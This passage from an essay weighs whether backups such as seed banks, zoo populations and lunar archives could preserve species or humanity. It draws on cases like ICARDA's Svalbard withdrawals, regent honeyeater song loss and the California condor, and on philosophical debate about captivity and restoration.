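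The best-known success involves crops. ICARDA, an international agricultural research centre, kept a large collection of wheat, barley, lentils and other dryland crops near Aleppo in Syria and had sent duplicates to the Svalbard vault. When the civil war cut its staff off from the collection, ICARDA withdrew about 38,000 samples from Svalbard in 2015 and more in 2017 and 2019. Its scientists grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco, rebuilt the working collection and sent fresh duplicates back to Svalbard.

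This is good evidence for backups, and it is what the vault's builders hoped for. But the organization that withdrew the seeds had deposited them itself only a few years earlier. It still had its catalogue, trained staff and access to farmland in two other countries. Farmers' knowledge of how to grow these crops had also survived outside the vault. An archive for use after human extinction would have none of these advantages.

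Storage also stops evolution. Rolston (2004), in *In Situ and Ex Situ Conservation*, objects that seeds evolved in ecosystems and "can continue only in ongoing ecosystems". The ICARDA seeds show that this is too strong as a claim about survival, but stored seeds do not adapt to changes in the field.

In *Selection for earlier flowering crop associated with climatic variations in the Sahel* (2011), Vigouroux and colleagues compared pearl millet seed collected from villages across Niger in 1976 with seed collected from the same villages in 2003, after decades of repeated drought. They grew both sets side by side for three seasons. The 2003 millet had a shorter life cycle and smaller plants, and a gene variant linked to early flowering had become more common. Farmers were still growing mostly the same varieties, and overall genetic diversity had not changed much. The millet in the fields had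 apparently adapted to drought, while the stored seed stayed as it was in 1976.

The evidence on disease is more mixed. In *The Red Queen and the seed bank* (2012), Jensen and colleagues compared Moroccan barley from seed banks with barley that farmers in the same localities had gone on growing. They exposed both to powdery mildew, a fungus that evolves along with its host. As expected, some of the stored barley was less resistant than its field-grown counterpart, but some was more resistant. The most resistant barley in the field trials came from farms. So continued cultivation helps a crop keep up with its pests in some cases but not all.

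Such a pause would probably matter less for human genes, because people would have gone through one generation between the two collections, while millet went through about 27. But culture can change a great deal within one generation. An archive completed in 2026 would contain no answer to anything people started arguing about in 2027.

It can also be useful that stored seeds do not evolve. The 1976 millet is still available, and a breeder who wants late-flowering plants for a wetter future might find it useful. A field population cannot retain every earlier version of itself. Many crop scientists therefore want both seed banks and farms, and a similar position on human records would be reasonable.

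### Songs and migration routes

Some of what a wild animal has is learned rather than carried in its genes. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 individuals left in the wild, has to learn its song. A young male has to find adult males other than his father to learn from, because his father stops singing while raising chicks and later drives them away. Finding other males was easy when honeyeaters travelled in flocks of hundreds.

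Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, found that 27% of wild male regent honeyeaters no longer sang the normal song of their region. Twelve per cent of males sang no honeyeater song and had learned the songs of other species, such as friarbirds and currawongs. Males with abnormal songs were less likely to have a mate, and those that had one were less likely to start a nest.

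These correlations don't prove that the songs caused the failures. Males with odd songs tended to live where honeyeaters were scarce, and *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that females would have been hard to find there anyway.

A later change in the wild song helps a little with this question. In the Blue Mountains, a few males had been singing a clipped version with half the syllables. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024) report in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* that this version went from 5% of males with known songs in 2015 to 91% in 2022, when they could find no males singing the full song. As the clipped song became normal, its singers became more successful at finding mates. Familiarity may have mattered more to females than complexity. But clipped singers who found mates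 were still less likely to nest than full singers had been in the earlier period, so the simpler song may have had some other disadvantage, or conditions may have got worse.

The zoo population had accidentally lost the wild song long before. The population was founded in 1995 with nestlings that had not yet learned to sing. Keepers then housed each year's young males together, away from adults. *Animal culture*, an overview of the field, reports that this was meant to increase breeding. The young males learned from one another and grew up singing something like the babble of juveniles. Keepers could have met every genetic target without noticing the loss.

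Starting in 2020, researchers tried to teach the zoo birds the full Blue Mountains song. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes trials over three breeding seasons. Some young males heard recordings of 25 wild males, played over loudspeakers from sunrise to sunset. Others lived with one of two adult males from the wild that still sang the full song.

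In the first season, no juveniles learned the song, either from recordings or from a single tutor housed with a large group of them, who mostly practised with one another. In the second season, the researchers put each tutor with only four young males and also played recordings, and eight birds learned the song. Recordings without a tutor failed again, even in small groups. Four of the successful pupils then became tutors, and another 19 birds learned the song in the third season. Some of the successful groups had live tutors but no recordings. By the end, 42% of the males in the zoo population sang songs that were statistically indistinguishable from the wild original.

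Restoring a song that the zoo population had lacked for 25 years took three years. By then the full song had vanished from the wild, so only zoo birds still sang it. It had reached them entirely through two wild males that happened to join the zoo in 2019.

The trials had some weaknesses, which Appleby and colleagues mostly admit. The trials involved few birds and had to fit around the zoo's normal work. In the first season the live tutor arrived late, when the oldest juveniles had already spent 2.5 months without one, so the size of the group may not have been the only reason for the failure. Nobody yet knows whether the new singers will breed better after release. They might do worse at first, because the remaining wild females are used to the clipped song.

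This is one of the closest things to a direct test of the backup argument in animals. The recordings were good, the birds were the right species, and they heard the song all day during the months when they were learning to sing. They still didn't learn it without a living singer. If the two tutors had died in 2019, the recordings would have preserved the information about the song, but no method the zoo tried with them would have got birds singing it again.

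Findings from other birds limit how far we can generalize. Crates and colleagues' 2025 review cites an experiment in which wild savannah sparrows learned songs from loudspeakers. It also describes captive zebra finches that began without adult tutors and developed a song like that of wild finches within four generations. Cirl buntings that conservationists moved to a new area sang fewer kinds of song at first, but the variety of their songs later recovered to the level of the source population.

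The zebra finches recovered the general form of their species' song, presumably because inherited tendencies guided what each generation copied. This doesn't mean they could have recovered a particular local song their ancestors sang. Similarly, people raised without a language might develop one over a few generations, but nobody would expect them to recreate a particular language such as Portuguese.

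In 2001, conservationists began to rebuild a migratory population of whooping cranes in eastern North America, where the species had been absent for more than a century. All of the birds came from captivity, so they had no experienced birds to follow. Pilots in ultralight aircraft led them on their first migration, after which the cranes flew alone or with one another. Mueller, O'Hara and colleagues analysed eight years of these flights in *Social learning of migratory performance* (2013). Cranes learned from older birds to keep closer to a straight path, and seven years of experience improved accuracy by 38%. Genetic relatedness made no detectable difference.

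The University of Maryland's *Whooping cranes stay the course when they follow a wise old bird* reports that individual cranes improved steadily until about the age of five. One guided journey was enough to restore a usable migration, but good navigation took several years and the company of older cranes. The case is encouraging for anyone who hopes that an artificial teacher could restart a tradition, although the pilots already knew the route and the aircraft only had to lead the way. Some cranes have since altered the tradition by stopping short of the wintering grounds the pilots showed them.

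Many herds of bighorn sheep and moose in the American West move uphill in spring, following the new growth of plants as the snow melts. *Is ungulate migration culturally transmitted?* (Jesmer, Merkle and colleagues, 2018) compared herds that had lived in one place for hundreds of years with animals that wildlife managers had moved to unfamiliar land. Most animals in the old herds migrated, but most of the newly moved animals at first did not. If migration were simply instinct, the moved animals should have kept migrating.

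Jesmer and colleagues compared sheep from herds more than 200 years old, sheep that had arrived within the past decade, and sheep and moose from herds established 10 to 110 years earlier, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Bighorn Sheep and Moose Learn Migration*. The older herds were better at finding good food. Transplanted herds gained this knowledge, but only after multiple decades. Because the researchers compared herds of different ages instead of following one herd over time, some other difference between the places could account for part of the pattern. Still, it is hard to explain why the newcomers stayed put unless they lacked something that the residents had learned.

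Matthew Kauffman, one of the researchers, says in Pitchstone Waters' *Learning to Migrate* that lost routes will probably take "many decades or even a century to re-learn". The sheep could relearn because they were alive and had land to explore. But they learned where to find food in their new home and did not recover the routes their ancestors had used elsewhere.

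## The dispute over the value of captive and restored species

Some conservationists would object to captivity even if better keepers one day solved the problems of inbreeding, adaptation to captivity and lost songs. They think a species in a zoo or a botanical garden has lost much of what made it worth saving, and a few have argued that letting it die out would be better. Their opponents think keeping a species in captivity is far better than losing it.

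### Rolston's argument

Rolston, who objected that seeds can continue only in ecosystems, has a more general argument against treating captivity as a success. It goes roughly like this:

- An organism is what it is in its habitat.
- Value lies in the continuing process of evolution as well as in the organisms it has produced.
- Captivity takes organisms out of their habitat and interrupts the process.
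- Ex situ conservation is therefore "always a means, never an end".

To support the claim about habitat, Rolston points out that a wild plant depends on particular insects and soil fungi, competes with its neighbours and scatters its own seed. In a botanical garden, staff choose a plant's surroundings and decide where its seeds go. He borrows an example from Aristotle, who said that a hand severed from a body used to be a hand but no longer is one. By the same reasoning, Rolston says, a wolf in a zoo "used to be a wolf". When feral goats were eating the rare plants of San Clemente Island, off California, botanists moved some of the plants, including a shrub called the bushmallow, to a garden in Santa Barbara. Rolston says on this account a bushmallow in the garden belongs to "an amputated species".

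The comparison with a hand seems too strong. A severed hand can't do anything that hands do, but a wolf in a zoo can eat, play, mate and raise cubs. Rolston himself says a plant has a good of its own, which it pursues by growing, repairing injuries and resisting disease. A bushmallow in Santa Barbara still does all of this, so it would be more accurate to call it a bushmallow with an impoverished life.

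Rolston's claim about process rests on the long history of life. Individual species come and go, but new ones have kept forming for billions of years, so he thinks conservationists should care about that process as much as about the species that exist now. *The ethics of species extinctions*, by Wienhues, Baard and colleagues, describes his related view that humans who cause an extinction commit a "superkilling", which ends an evolutionary lineage and everything that might have come from it. A garden preserves a species as it is now but stops it from evolving further.

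This is a good reason to prefer a wild population to a captive one, but it does not show that ex situ conservation is never an end. If value lies in the process as well as the product, saving the product saves some of the value. Rolston's conclusion would follow if organisms had no value apart from the process, but he says that individual plants are valuable in themselves. His argument does support a weaker conclusion that many zoo biologists would accept, which is that captivity saves less than protection in the wild does and that keepers should return a species to its habitat if they can.

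Other theories of value are more favorable to captive species. Wienhues and colleagues describe the philosopher Ronald Sandler's view that species have no objective value of their own but can still be valuable because people care about them. If so, a captive species has as much of this value as people give it. In *Bears or butterflies?*, Palmer, Kasperbauer and Sandøe (2018) note that people value some species for their beauty or charisma, and that these values persist even when a species has no natural habitat left.

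Rolston also considers returning a species to the wild. He distinguishes a restoration from a replica, such as a modern copy of the *Niña*, one of Columbus's ships. Shipwrights build the copy from scratch, and it could float beside the original, whereas a restoration continues the original and so can't exist alongside it. Replacing a few felled trees restores a forest, but a forest planted on land that miners have stripped bare is a replica.

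Rolston compares a restorer to a doctor who sets a broken arm. The doctor holds the pieces in place while the body heals itself, and nobody calls the healed arm an artificial limb. Similarly, once people plant the missing species and withdraw, rain, fire and natural selection take over again and the plants gradually become wild. But the break in their history remains. He says we are glad when an arm heals but would rather not have broken it, and he thinks a restored area has permanently lost some of its value.

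This is a large concession, because it means that captivity need not destroy wildness permanently. The remaining loss is historical, and its importance is hard to judge. Volcanoes and ice sheets have also interrupted the history of many forests, and few people value the forests that grew afterwards any less. Rolston seems to be bothered that humans caused the interruption, which may be a reason to blame the humans but not to value the forest less.

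### Elliot and Katz on origins

The philosopher Robert Elliot gave the best-known argument that origins matter. His paper *Faking Nature* (1982) imagines a company that wants to mine sand dunes and promises to rebuild them afterwards. Elliot calls the claim that rebuilding the dunes would restore their full value "the restoration thesis". He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the company can rebuild them perfectly.

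Elliot thinks something would still be missing. If someone promised you a Vermeer and gave you an exact replica of one that had been destroyed, you would be disappointed. He also imagines owning a beautiful bone carving and then learning that its maker killed a person to get the bone. The carving has not changed, but it is reasonable to value it less. Elliot concludes that an object's value can depend on how it came to exist, and that part of the value of wild places is that people did not make them.

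The bone example is a strong reply to the view that two identical objects must have the same value, but it shows only that some origins matter. Unlike killing somebody, planting a tree isn't wrong. The Vermeer is also a special case, because we admire paintings partly as particular people's achievements, and the dunes are nobody's achievement.

Elliot accepts that nature is not a work of art, but he thinks that knowing the origins of either properly affects how we see it. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash, but valued it less after learning that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burnt down. Many readers will recognize this reaction, but someone else might learn the same fact and admire the trees just as much, and that person would not obviously be mistaken.

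His conclusion is fairly modest. He thinks restored land has some value, and he allows that other considerations can outweigh the value of an untouched origin. He advises environmentalists to argue mainly that restoration doesn't work, since that objection appeals to people with many different values.

Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, replies that Elliot's comparison with forgery fits only some restorations. Light calls a restoration malicious if people offer it as an excuse for doing damage, and benevolent if they are repairing past damage. Malicious restoration is like offering to swap a painting for a copy, while benevolent restoration is more like cleaning and mending a damaged painting, which usually preserves its value. Most captive breeding is benevolent in this sense, because keepers step in after hunters, farmers or introduced animals have nearly wiped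 out the species.

Forgery is an even worse comparison for captive animals. A condor chick in a zoo hatches from an egg that a condor laid, so it has the ancestry that makes it a condor, even on the strictest historical view of species. It lacks a wild upbringing, but it isn't a copy. Elliot's argument is stronger against Colossal's "dire wolves", which don't descend from dire wolves.

Eric Katz takes a stricter view than Elliot. In *Artefacts and Functions*, Katz (1993) defines artefacts as things that exist because of some human purpose. He says a forest becomes an artefact if people manage it, even if their only aim is to copy nature. He also borrows Kant's idea that we should treat autonomous beings as ends and not merely as means. He argues that natural systems are autonomous in the sense that nobody designed them, so managing them is a kind of domination. In *The rewilding paradox*,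 Katz extends this charge to rewilding, the attempt to create wilderness free from human intervention.

Some philosophers reply to Katz that restoration can be a partnership. *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration* (King 2019) defends it as collaboration. Ladkin argues that restorers avoid domination if they work alongside nature, aim at healthy and diverse land, learn from the land and take account of its own "projects". These are sensible rules, but a prairie can neither agree to collaborate nor object to being dominated, which is a problem for both the partnership view and Katz's charge of domination.

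Children are also a problem for Katz's definition. He grants that a child is not an artefact even if its parents had it on purpose. If the parents' plan does not make a baby an artefact, why should a zoo's breeding plan make a chick one? Katz might answer that the chick has a function, to help save its species. But parents sometimes have a child to carry on the family, and that child is still not an artefact.

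### The case for captivity

For *Captive for Life*, Braverman (2014) interviewed conservation biologists and zoo managers, many of whom doubted that a sharp line separates captive animals from wild ones. Hamish Currie of Back to Africa said that few truly wild places are left in Africa. Animals live in smaller and smaller pockets of land, where people may have to manage them. The zoo biologist William Conway criticized the phrase "original habitat" because a species' original habitat depends on the date we choose. He said that mammoths lived in what is now the Bronx 11,000 years ago, and polar bears in the south of France 18,000 years ago.

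Elliot had anticipated part of this objection. He said that drawing a boundary around a national park does not turn the land inside it into an artefact, because preventing damage is different from repairing it. This answer works well for fences and patrols, but less well when rangers feed and vaccinate the animals and move them between parks. Still, the difference between a savanna and a cage matters even if some cases fall in between.

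Since 2010, some scientists at the IUCN have promoted an approach called One Plan. Planners consider all populations of a species together, whether they live in parks, zoos or something in between, and exchange animals between them. The population biologist Robert Lacy told Braverman that captive populations are mostly not viable on their own, and that the wild population isn't either. Exchanging animals helps captive populations by bringing new genetic variation into zoos.

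Some hand-raised African penguins are hard to classify as wild or captive. The fish the species eats have moved east, and parents can swim only about 20 kilometres from the nest to find food. When the fish are farther away, the chicks starve. Conservationists have raised starving chicks by hand and released some of them in other places. Whether these penguins count as wild or captive does not seem very important as long as they do well.

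However, the One Plan approach needs a wild population, or at least somewhere to put one. Braverman's interviewees disagreed about species that have neither. The philosopher Robert Loftin, whom she quotes, argued that keeping a species alive "even in a cage" leaves some options open, because habitats may recover and public attitudes may change. Christoph Schwitzer of Bristol Zoo said every species has inherent value and he did not want his children to grow up without blue-eyed black lemurs. Chris Draper, of the animal welfare group Born Free, thought there was no point in capturing the last animals without restoring their habitat. He called captive breeding in such cases little more than "a costly diversion".

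Loftin's argument is persuasive if keeping the option open is cheap and the animals live reasonably well. It gets weaker as costs rise and a return to the wild becomes less likely. Palmer and colleagues cite a survey of carnivore reintroductions in which 48.5% of the populations taken from the wild survived for 6 to 18 months after release, compared with 19% of those taken from captivity.

Training can improve captive animals' odds of surviving in the wild. Keulartz (2023), in *Towards a Futureproof Zoo*, describes the recovery of the black-footed ferret, which was down to 18 animals in 1986. Many hundreds now live on the Wyoming prairie, but the first ferrets released did not know to hide from predators. Researchers chased ferrets with a stuffed badger on wheels and fired rubber bands at them, until the ferrets started riding on the badger. Letting them live in a real prairie dog burrow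 and kill prairie dogs before release worked better. Keulartz reports that ferrets trained this way survive at ten times the rate of ferrets released straight from a cage.

Keulartz recommends a "bifocal" view, in which zoos treat each animal both as an individual that needs care and as a member of a species that needs protection. These aims can conflict. In 2014, Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius because he did not fit its breeding programme. The philosopher Tom Regan would reject any attempt to balance the two aims, since he held that only individuals, not species, have rights. Keulartz seems right that most people care about both individuals and species, but his view doesn't settle how much an animal may suffer for the sake of its species.

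### The California condor

The California condor is a useful test because people on both sides said what they thought before anyone knew the outcome. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California condor recovery* reports that only 23 condors were left in 1982. Conway, who remembered 22, served on a committee that considered whether to capture them. He recalled that a large and vocal group of critics said "Better dead than bred!" and that when the committee replied that the birds would die if left in the wild, the critics said that was fine.

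Braverman quotes two arguments for leaving the last wild California condors alone. The ornithologist Rich Stallcup wanted people to admit that they had ruined things for the condor long ago, apologize, and let the last birds fly until they died with dignity. The environmentalist David Brower said that a condor is only 5% bone and feathers and that the other 95% is place. In 1986, the National Audubon Society sued to stop the government from capturing the remaining wild birds. It won a preliminary injunction, but an appeals court overturned the injunction and called the decision to capture the birds "manifestly defensible". By 1987, every living California condor was in captivity.

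Condor releases began in 1992. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) lists 607 condors at the end of 2025, with 392 in the wild and 215 in captivity. The local news site BenitoLink reported a later count of 596 in 2026. It also reported the first condor nest in the far north of California in more than a century, although the nest failed.

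These numbers are strong evidence against the case for letting the condor die out. Stallcup was wrong to call the birds "doomed". Even Brower's remark that a condor is mostly place now looks like an argument for the capture, which allowed condors to return to places where none had lived for generations.

It is less clear that the condor is wild again in Rolston's sense, which requires people to step back. From 2023 to 2025, 50 chicks fledged in the wild and 123 free-flying condors died, while the programme released 129 birds from captivity. These were not typical years, because bird flu killed 21 condors in 2023, but even in 2025, 22 birds died and only 16 fledged. The wild flock would probably shrink without the zoos.

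The main cause is lead poisoning, which accounts for half of the 324 deaths since 1992 whose cause is known. Condors swallow bullet fragments when they eat animals that were shot. People still look after even the condors that hatched in the wild. The Peregrine Fund's *A Season of Growth for California Condors, and a Celebration to Come* (2026) reports that biologists trapped and tested all four young birds that had fledged in the Arizona–Utah flock in 2025, and treated two for lead poisoning.

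In other respects the flock has begun to manage without people. The Peregrine Fund's *New Wings Over Arizona* says that experienced wild condors show newly released birds where to find food and safe places to sleep. The first birds released in 1992 had no wild condors to follow. Condors are therefore passing on knowledge in the wild again, though it may differ from what the condors of 1982 knew.

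Other species have gone extinct in human care, so a critic could call the condor lucky. If a breeding programme fails, the species ends up extinct, as it would have if nobody had tried. The case for letting a species die therefore has to rest on the burdens of the attempt, including those on the animals. One male condor, Xol-xol, did not choose to enter the breeding programme in 1982, but he has since fathered 44 offspring, and his descendants have benefited from it.

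### Does a backup weaken protection?

Many critics of captivity worry less about the captive animals than about how captivity affects people's behavior. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take less care. Rolston fears something similar in conservation, and imagines a doctor who sets broken arms so well that his patients become careless and break twice as many. He predicts that developers will point to seed banks and botanical gardens when they want to build on a rare plant's habitat, and that zoos and gardens "will undermine the imperative to conserve existing sites".

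There is some evidence that people use backups in this way. Elliot quotes Doug Anthony, then Australia's deputy prime minister, who suggested that sand mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about the mining companies' reclamation work. The US interior secretary made similar remarks after the dire wolf announcement. But these examples show only that politicians make the argument. Both men may have already wanted fewer restrictions and used the promise of a backup as an excuse. An official inquiry into Fraser Island had already called successful rehabilitation irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area.

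Having a backup population does not always stop people from protecting a species in the wild. In one of Rolston's own examples, some of San Clemente Island's plants were already safe in Santa Barbara, but US authorities still removed about 14,000 goats from the island and shot about 15,000 more, despite lawsuits from animal rights advocates. California also banned lead ammunition, first in the condor's range and then statewide, long after a captive flock existed. Palmer and colleagues report that by 2008, members of the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums were contributing over $350 million a year to conservation in the field.

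That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not measure what zoo visitors and donors would have given to field conservation if there had been no zoos, or whether governments spent less because zoos spent more. A better test would compare similar species with and without captive populations, and check whether their habitats lost protection after captive breeding began. Neither Rolston nor Elliot cites such a study. Moral hazard is a reasonable worry, but nobody in this debate has shown that its effect is large.

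Conservationists have also adopted rules that may limit the problem. According to Braverman, the Convention on Biological Diversity asks countries to use ex situ measures mainly to complement protection in the wild, and the IUCN does not count a species as conserved if it survives only in captivity. People who build archives of human culture have no comparable rule, so they could describe a finished archive as having saved humanity.

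Even so, a library on the Moon would probably not make many people careless about human extinction. A developer who destroys a rare plant's habitat loses nothing personally, whereas people who risked human extinction would be risking their own lives and their children's. The danger of carelessness is greater when the people deciding don't bear the loss, as when a government pays to record a minority's customs and then feels free to stop supporting the people who practise them. A convinced successionist has concluded that there is less to lose from extinction, which is different from being careless about it.

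### How far the dispute applies to people

Stallcup spoke of the condors' dignity, but as far as anyone knows, condors have no opinion about whether they die with dignity. People have strong views about captivity and can state them. If the last humans had to choose between extinction and life in an enclosure, the choice should be theirs. It would be presumptuous for an outsider to say "better dead than bred" on their behalf, or to lock them up for the good of the species. Many people would probably accept confinement rather than die, but they might be less willing to have children who could never leave, since the children would have no say.

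It is also unclear what counts as the wild for humans. Elliot defines natural things as roughly those that human activity has not modified, and no human society fits that description. Rolston says that people come into the world "quite unfinished" and that culture completes them. So humans have no original habitat that they would be leaving by living in a city or a space station. Brower's figure of 95% place would not apply to people, since families move to other continents and remain fully human.

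Self-direction seems a better counterpart. Imagine a community that lives in its ancestral valley, where kindly keepers supply the food, choose who has children with whom and decide what the schools teach. Another community lives on a space station and makes these decisions for itself. The people in the valley have kept their habitat, but the people on the station are closer to what a wild condor has and a captive one lacks. Katz's talk of domination is also much more convincing here than it was for forests, because people have plans of their own that keepers can override. (Human populations kept by AI systems would raise the same issue.)

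Self-direction comes in degrees, as wildness does. Everyone grows up under rules that other people made, and nobody chooses their first language. Elliot's distinction between protecting a park and remaking it also applies to how governments treat people. A government that defends its citizens from invaders leaves them free to run their lives, while one that arranges their marriages does not. Conway could fairly say that no habitat is truly original, but that doesn't make a zoo as good as the wild, and a well-run prison isn't a free society just because nobody is perfectly free.

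Zoos routinely assign mates, transfer animals and occasionally cull them, which would be intolerable if done to people. Keulartz hopes to balance the good of the individual against the good of the species, but with humans, most of us would put the individual first nearly every time. A plan that assigned partners to keep 90% of human genetic variation would preserve *Homo sapiens* but take away the freedom to choose a partner, which many people would rank above the survival of the species.

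A broken history may matter more for humans than for plants. Rolston remarks that after a generation or so, restored plants "do not know their interrupted history", but people would know theirs if someone told them. A community that had learned its songs and laws from recordings, after a gap of several centuries, might feel that they were not quite its own, or it might be proud of having recovered them. The success of a community's restoration, unlike a forest's, would depend partly on how its members felt about it.

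The most important difference between a captive species and an archive is that the species still has living members, whose lives can go well or badly. A caged condor can eat, preen, raise a chick and perhaps one day leave. Loftin's claim that a captive species is better than none does not support the record argument, because the claim depends on the animals being alive now and perhaps returning to the wild later.

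Critics of captivity give even less support to the argument that records can preserve a species. If a living bushmallow in a garden is an amputated plant, a description in a book preserves still less of it. So although conservationists disagree sharply about zoos, few on either side have reason to think that records alone would save a species.

One exception might be Brendan Cline's view, as described by Wienhues and colleagues, that much of the badness of extinction lies in the loss of "irreplaceable design", meaning the intricate structures and strategies that evolution took so long to produce. A sufficiently detailed record could perhaps preserve a design. But Cline means design embodied in living organisms, and says we recognize its value when we feel awe at it. In a world that contained only records, no organism would embody the designs and no one would feel awe at them.

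## Whether stored records could bring humanity back

The backup argument depends on the prediction that if humanity died out, someone could use our records to make people again and teach them our culture. An archive could last for a billion years and still fail as a backup because nobody found it, nobody could read it or nobody wanted to bring us back.

### A message for the next civilization

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) give a detailed version of the argument in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*. They imagine a catastrophe that kills every human but spares much other life. Another technological species might then evolve on Earth in about 100 million years. That would leave enough time, since they cite an estimate that complex life has about 600 million years left.

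One proposal is to bury an archive on the Moon, because erosion and moving continents would eventually destroy most of what we leave on Earth. The archive would hold DNA from hundreds of people, books, films, a snapshot of the internet and recordings of how people bring up children. Its estimated minimum size is about 100 gigabytes, roughly ten times the text of the English Wikipedia. A pattern of craters or trenches on the surface would mark the place.

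Turchin and Denkenberger describe a trade that would give the finders a reason to revive us. We tell them how our civilization ended, which might help them avoid the same fate, and they bring us back in return. The two sides could never negotiate, so the deal is "acausal", meaning that each side does its part because it expects the other to do likewise.

They admit that the finders could take the information and revive nobody. This seems a serious weakness, because by then the finders would already have everything we could offer. Gratitude or a sense of fairness might still move them, but our own behaviour isn't encouraging. Scientists have most of the Neanderthal genome, and as the paper notes, people currently consider it unethical to bring Neanderthals back. (Neanderthals left no request, though, and our archive would contain one.)

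Turchin and Denkenberger also concede that DNA would not be enough. They say someone raised without human culture "cannot be regarded as a true human", and cite feral children as an example. That is too harsh, since a neglected child is a human being who deserves our care. But they are right that the finders would have to restore a culture as well as a species. They suggest the finders might use advanced AI to model the surroundings a human child needs.

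Adding a disc of up to one kilogram to an already planned lander would cost around $1 million. A one-tonne lander built for the purpose would cost about $1 billion. The paper gives no numerical probability of success, but it calls the chances for a single cheap disc "minuscule" because the disc would most likely be lost. It also doesn't claim that the project is more cost-effective than other ways of reducing the risk of extinction.

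They also concede that the finders would already have a civilization, so reviving ours would add much less value than having one civilization instead of none. Someone who wants the future to contain flourishing lives of any kind should accept this, but someone who cares about humans in particular may not.

### What has reached the Moon

Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library* describes three attempts by the Arch Mission Foundation to put a library on the Moon. The first library hit the surface at more than 3,000 kilometres an hour when an Israeli lander crashed in 2019. Nova Spivack, a co-founder of Arch Mission, thinks it is very likely intact. The second burned up over the Pacific in January 2024 after its lander leaked propellant. The third landed about 300 kilometres from the lunar south pole on 22 February 2024. Its lander, Odysseus, came down on its side, according to Astronomy's *How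 the Moon can save Earth*, but Long Now Foundation reports that the library arrived intact.

The 2019 library was a disc about the size of a DVD. Four of its layers held more than 20,000 pages as tiny images, which a finder could see with a microscope. The rest, about 200 gigabytes, was digital, so a finder would have to work out how to decode it.

A library on the Moon's surface may not last nearly as long as the billions of years Arch Mission promises for its archives. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that a one-kilogram meteoroid hits a given 10-by-10-metre patch of lunar ground about once in 25 million years. The blast and debris could destroy a lander there. At that rate, the chance of going 100 million years without a hit is e⁻⁴, or a little under 2%. A small, tough disc might outlast the lander around it, but burying the archive several metres deep, which nobody has done yet, would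 be much safer.

### Multiplying the steps

A backup works only if every step succeeds. The figures below are illustrative guesses, not estimates from any source. We assume that humans have died out, other complex life has survived, and the archive is properly buried. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if all the steps above it have, so we can multiply them.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Gain if the step were certain |
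|---|---|---|
| The archive survives 100 million years | 50% | 2 times |
| Another civilization arises or arrives, and finds it | 5% | 20 times |
| The finders understand it | 30% | 3.3 times |
| They are able to rebuild people and culture | 50% | 2 times |
| They want to | 10% | 10 times |

The product is 0.0375%, or about 1 in 2,700. If a $1 billion lander provided that chance, each expected revival would cost about $2.7 trillion, even assuming the right sort of catastrophe happened. Someone who thinks humanity's return is worth almost any price could still consider that worthwhile.

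Whether stored records could bring humanity back depends mostly on whether anyone finds them, and there may be nobody to do so. As far as anyone knows, Earth has produced only one technological species in some 600 million years of complex animal life. That tells us little about the odds of another, because if there had been none, nobody would be here to ask. Turchin and Denkenberger call the beacon the most important part of the message, but it helps only if somebody eventually notices it.

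Readers can substitute their own figures. In this example, even perfect storage would at most double the total. Storage would be the weakest step only if every other step were more likely than not to succeed, which seems very optimistic.

Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, avoid most of these steps by choosing different readers. They propose a data store for people who are already living on the Moon when disaster strikes Earth. Like the black box of an aircraft, it would go on recording until the end, using a laser link from the ground. They calculate that a steady 622 megabits a second would carry more than 10¹⁵ bytes a year, enough to keep up with new books and research papers. (NASA reached that speed in its 2013 test from the Moon to Earth, but managed only 20 megabits a second in the direction the archive would need.)

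These readers would know where the archive was, speak its languages and have every reason to use it. The storage would need to last years rather than geological ages. The main weakness, which Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the settlement would have to support itself without Earth, and no settlement exists yet. The plan also doesn't bring humanity back, because the settlers would be living humans. It is closer to ICARDA withdrawing its own seeds from Svalbard.

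### Why a record needs a reader

Archivists have a standard that deals with this problem. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025) is the third edition of the "open archival information system" (OAIS) model. Under this model, an archive includes not just stored data but also an organization and staff who have accepted responsibility for preserving information and making it available to somebody.

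Three of the standard's terms are useful here:

- The designated community is the group of people for whom the archive keeps the information.
- Their knowledge base is what they already know.
- Representation information is whatever else they need to turn the stored data into something they can understand.

Dal Libraries' *Representation information* gives the example of FITS, a file format that astronomers use. To read a FITS file, a user might need the document that defines the format, plus a dictionary for any keywords that aren't in it. But that document is also a record, and a user who can't read English would need a grammar written in a language they do know. The explanations can stop only when they reach something the user already knows.

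An archive's work is never quite finished, because what people know changes. ISO defines "long term" as any period long enough for changes in technology, or in the community's knowledge, to matter. If readers stop learning Latin, staff can add translations, but an unattended archive has no staff to notice the change. Its builders also can't know what needs explaining if they don't know who will find it.

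Arch Mission tries to solve this with what Spivack calls a "staircase of knowledge", which leads from a picture primer to the encoded files. This is sensible, but it assumes that the finders have something like our eyesight and recognize a drawing as a drawing. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* describes a 73,000-year-old drawing of crosshatched red triangles on a piece of rock from Blombos Cave in South Africa. The artist was human and the drawing is still visible, but nobody knows what it meant. A primer would do better than a single drawing because its designers could repeat each idea in many forms, but it would have to work for readers far more distant from us than the artist was.

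Two scripts from Bronze Age Crete help show what makes a record readable. In 1900, Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets in both scripts at Knossos. Scholars had no translation of the later script, Linear B. Alice Kober found regular patterns in the endings of its words, and Michael Ventris used such patterns to work out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel. He then guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. In 1952, he found that the resulting sounds spelled words in an early form of Greek. Because scholars knew Greek, they could check his solution and read lists of sheep, chariots and oil.

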